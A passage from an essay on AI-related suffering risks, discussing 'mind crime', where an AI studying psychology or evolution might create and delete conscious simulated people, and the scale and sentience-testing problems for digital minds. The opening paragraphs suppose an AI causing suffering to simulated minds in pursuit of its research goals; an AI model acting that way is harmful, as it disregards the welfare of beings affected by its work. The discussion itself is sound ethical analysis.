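Simulations raise a similar problem. An AI studying human psychology could simulate people in so much detail that they were conscious, put them in different situations and delete them afterwards. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth to estimate how often intelligence evolves, and so repeat the suffering of countless wild animals. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of simulated minds "mind crime".

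A cruder simulation would often be good enough, just as weather forecasters don't need to simulate every molecule of air. But the more an experiment depended on how a real person would react, the harder it might be to leave consciousness out. An AI that had finished studying living humans could still have reasons to create simulated ones.

This applies the farming precedent to the minds that replace humans instead of to humans themselves. Premise 5 is easy to defend for worker programs and simulated people, because an AI would create them only if they were useful. A substitute that needs fewer resources could still make any one kind obsolete, but it might also be a mind. The scale could also be far larger than that of farming. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a trillion of them were suffering, that would be 10 trillion minds, over 300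 times the number of land animals now alive on farms.

Premise 3 becomes much harder to test, because the painkiller tests and shared ancestry that support the case for hens don't help with software. A program trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any, and a program that steers a mining robot might feel pain without being able to describe it.

Replacing one kind of useful animal doesn't necessarily reduce the number of sentient beings in use. For example, cattle took over most of the pasture that American farm horses had grazed.
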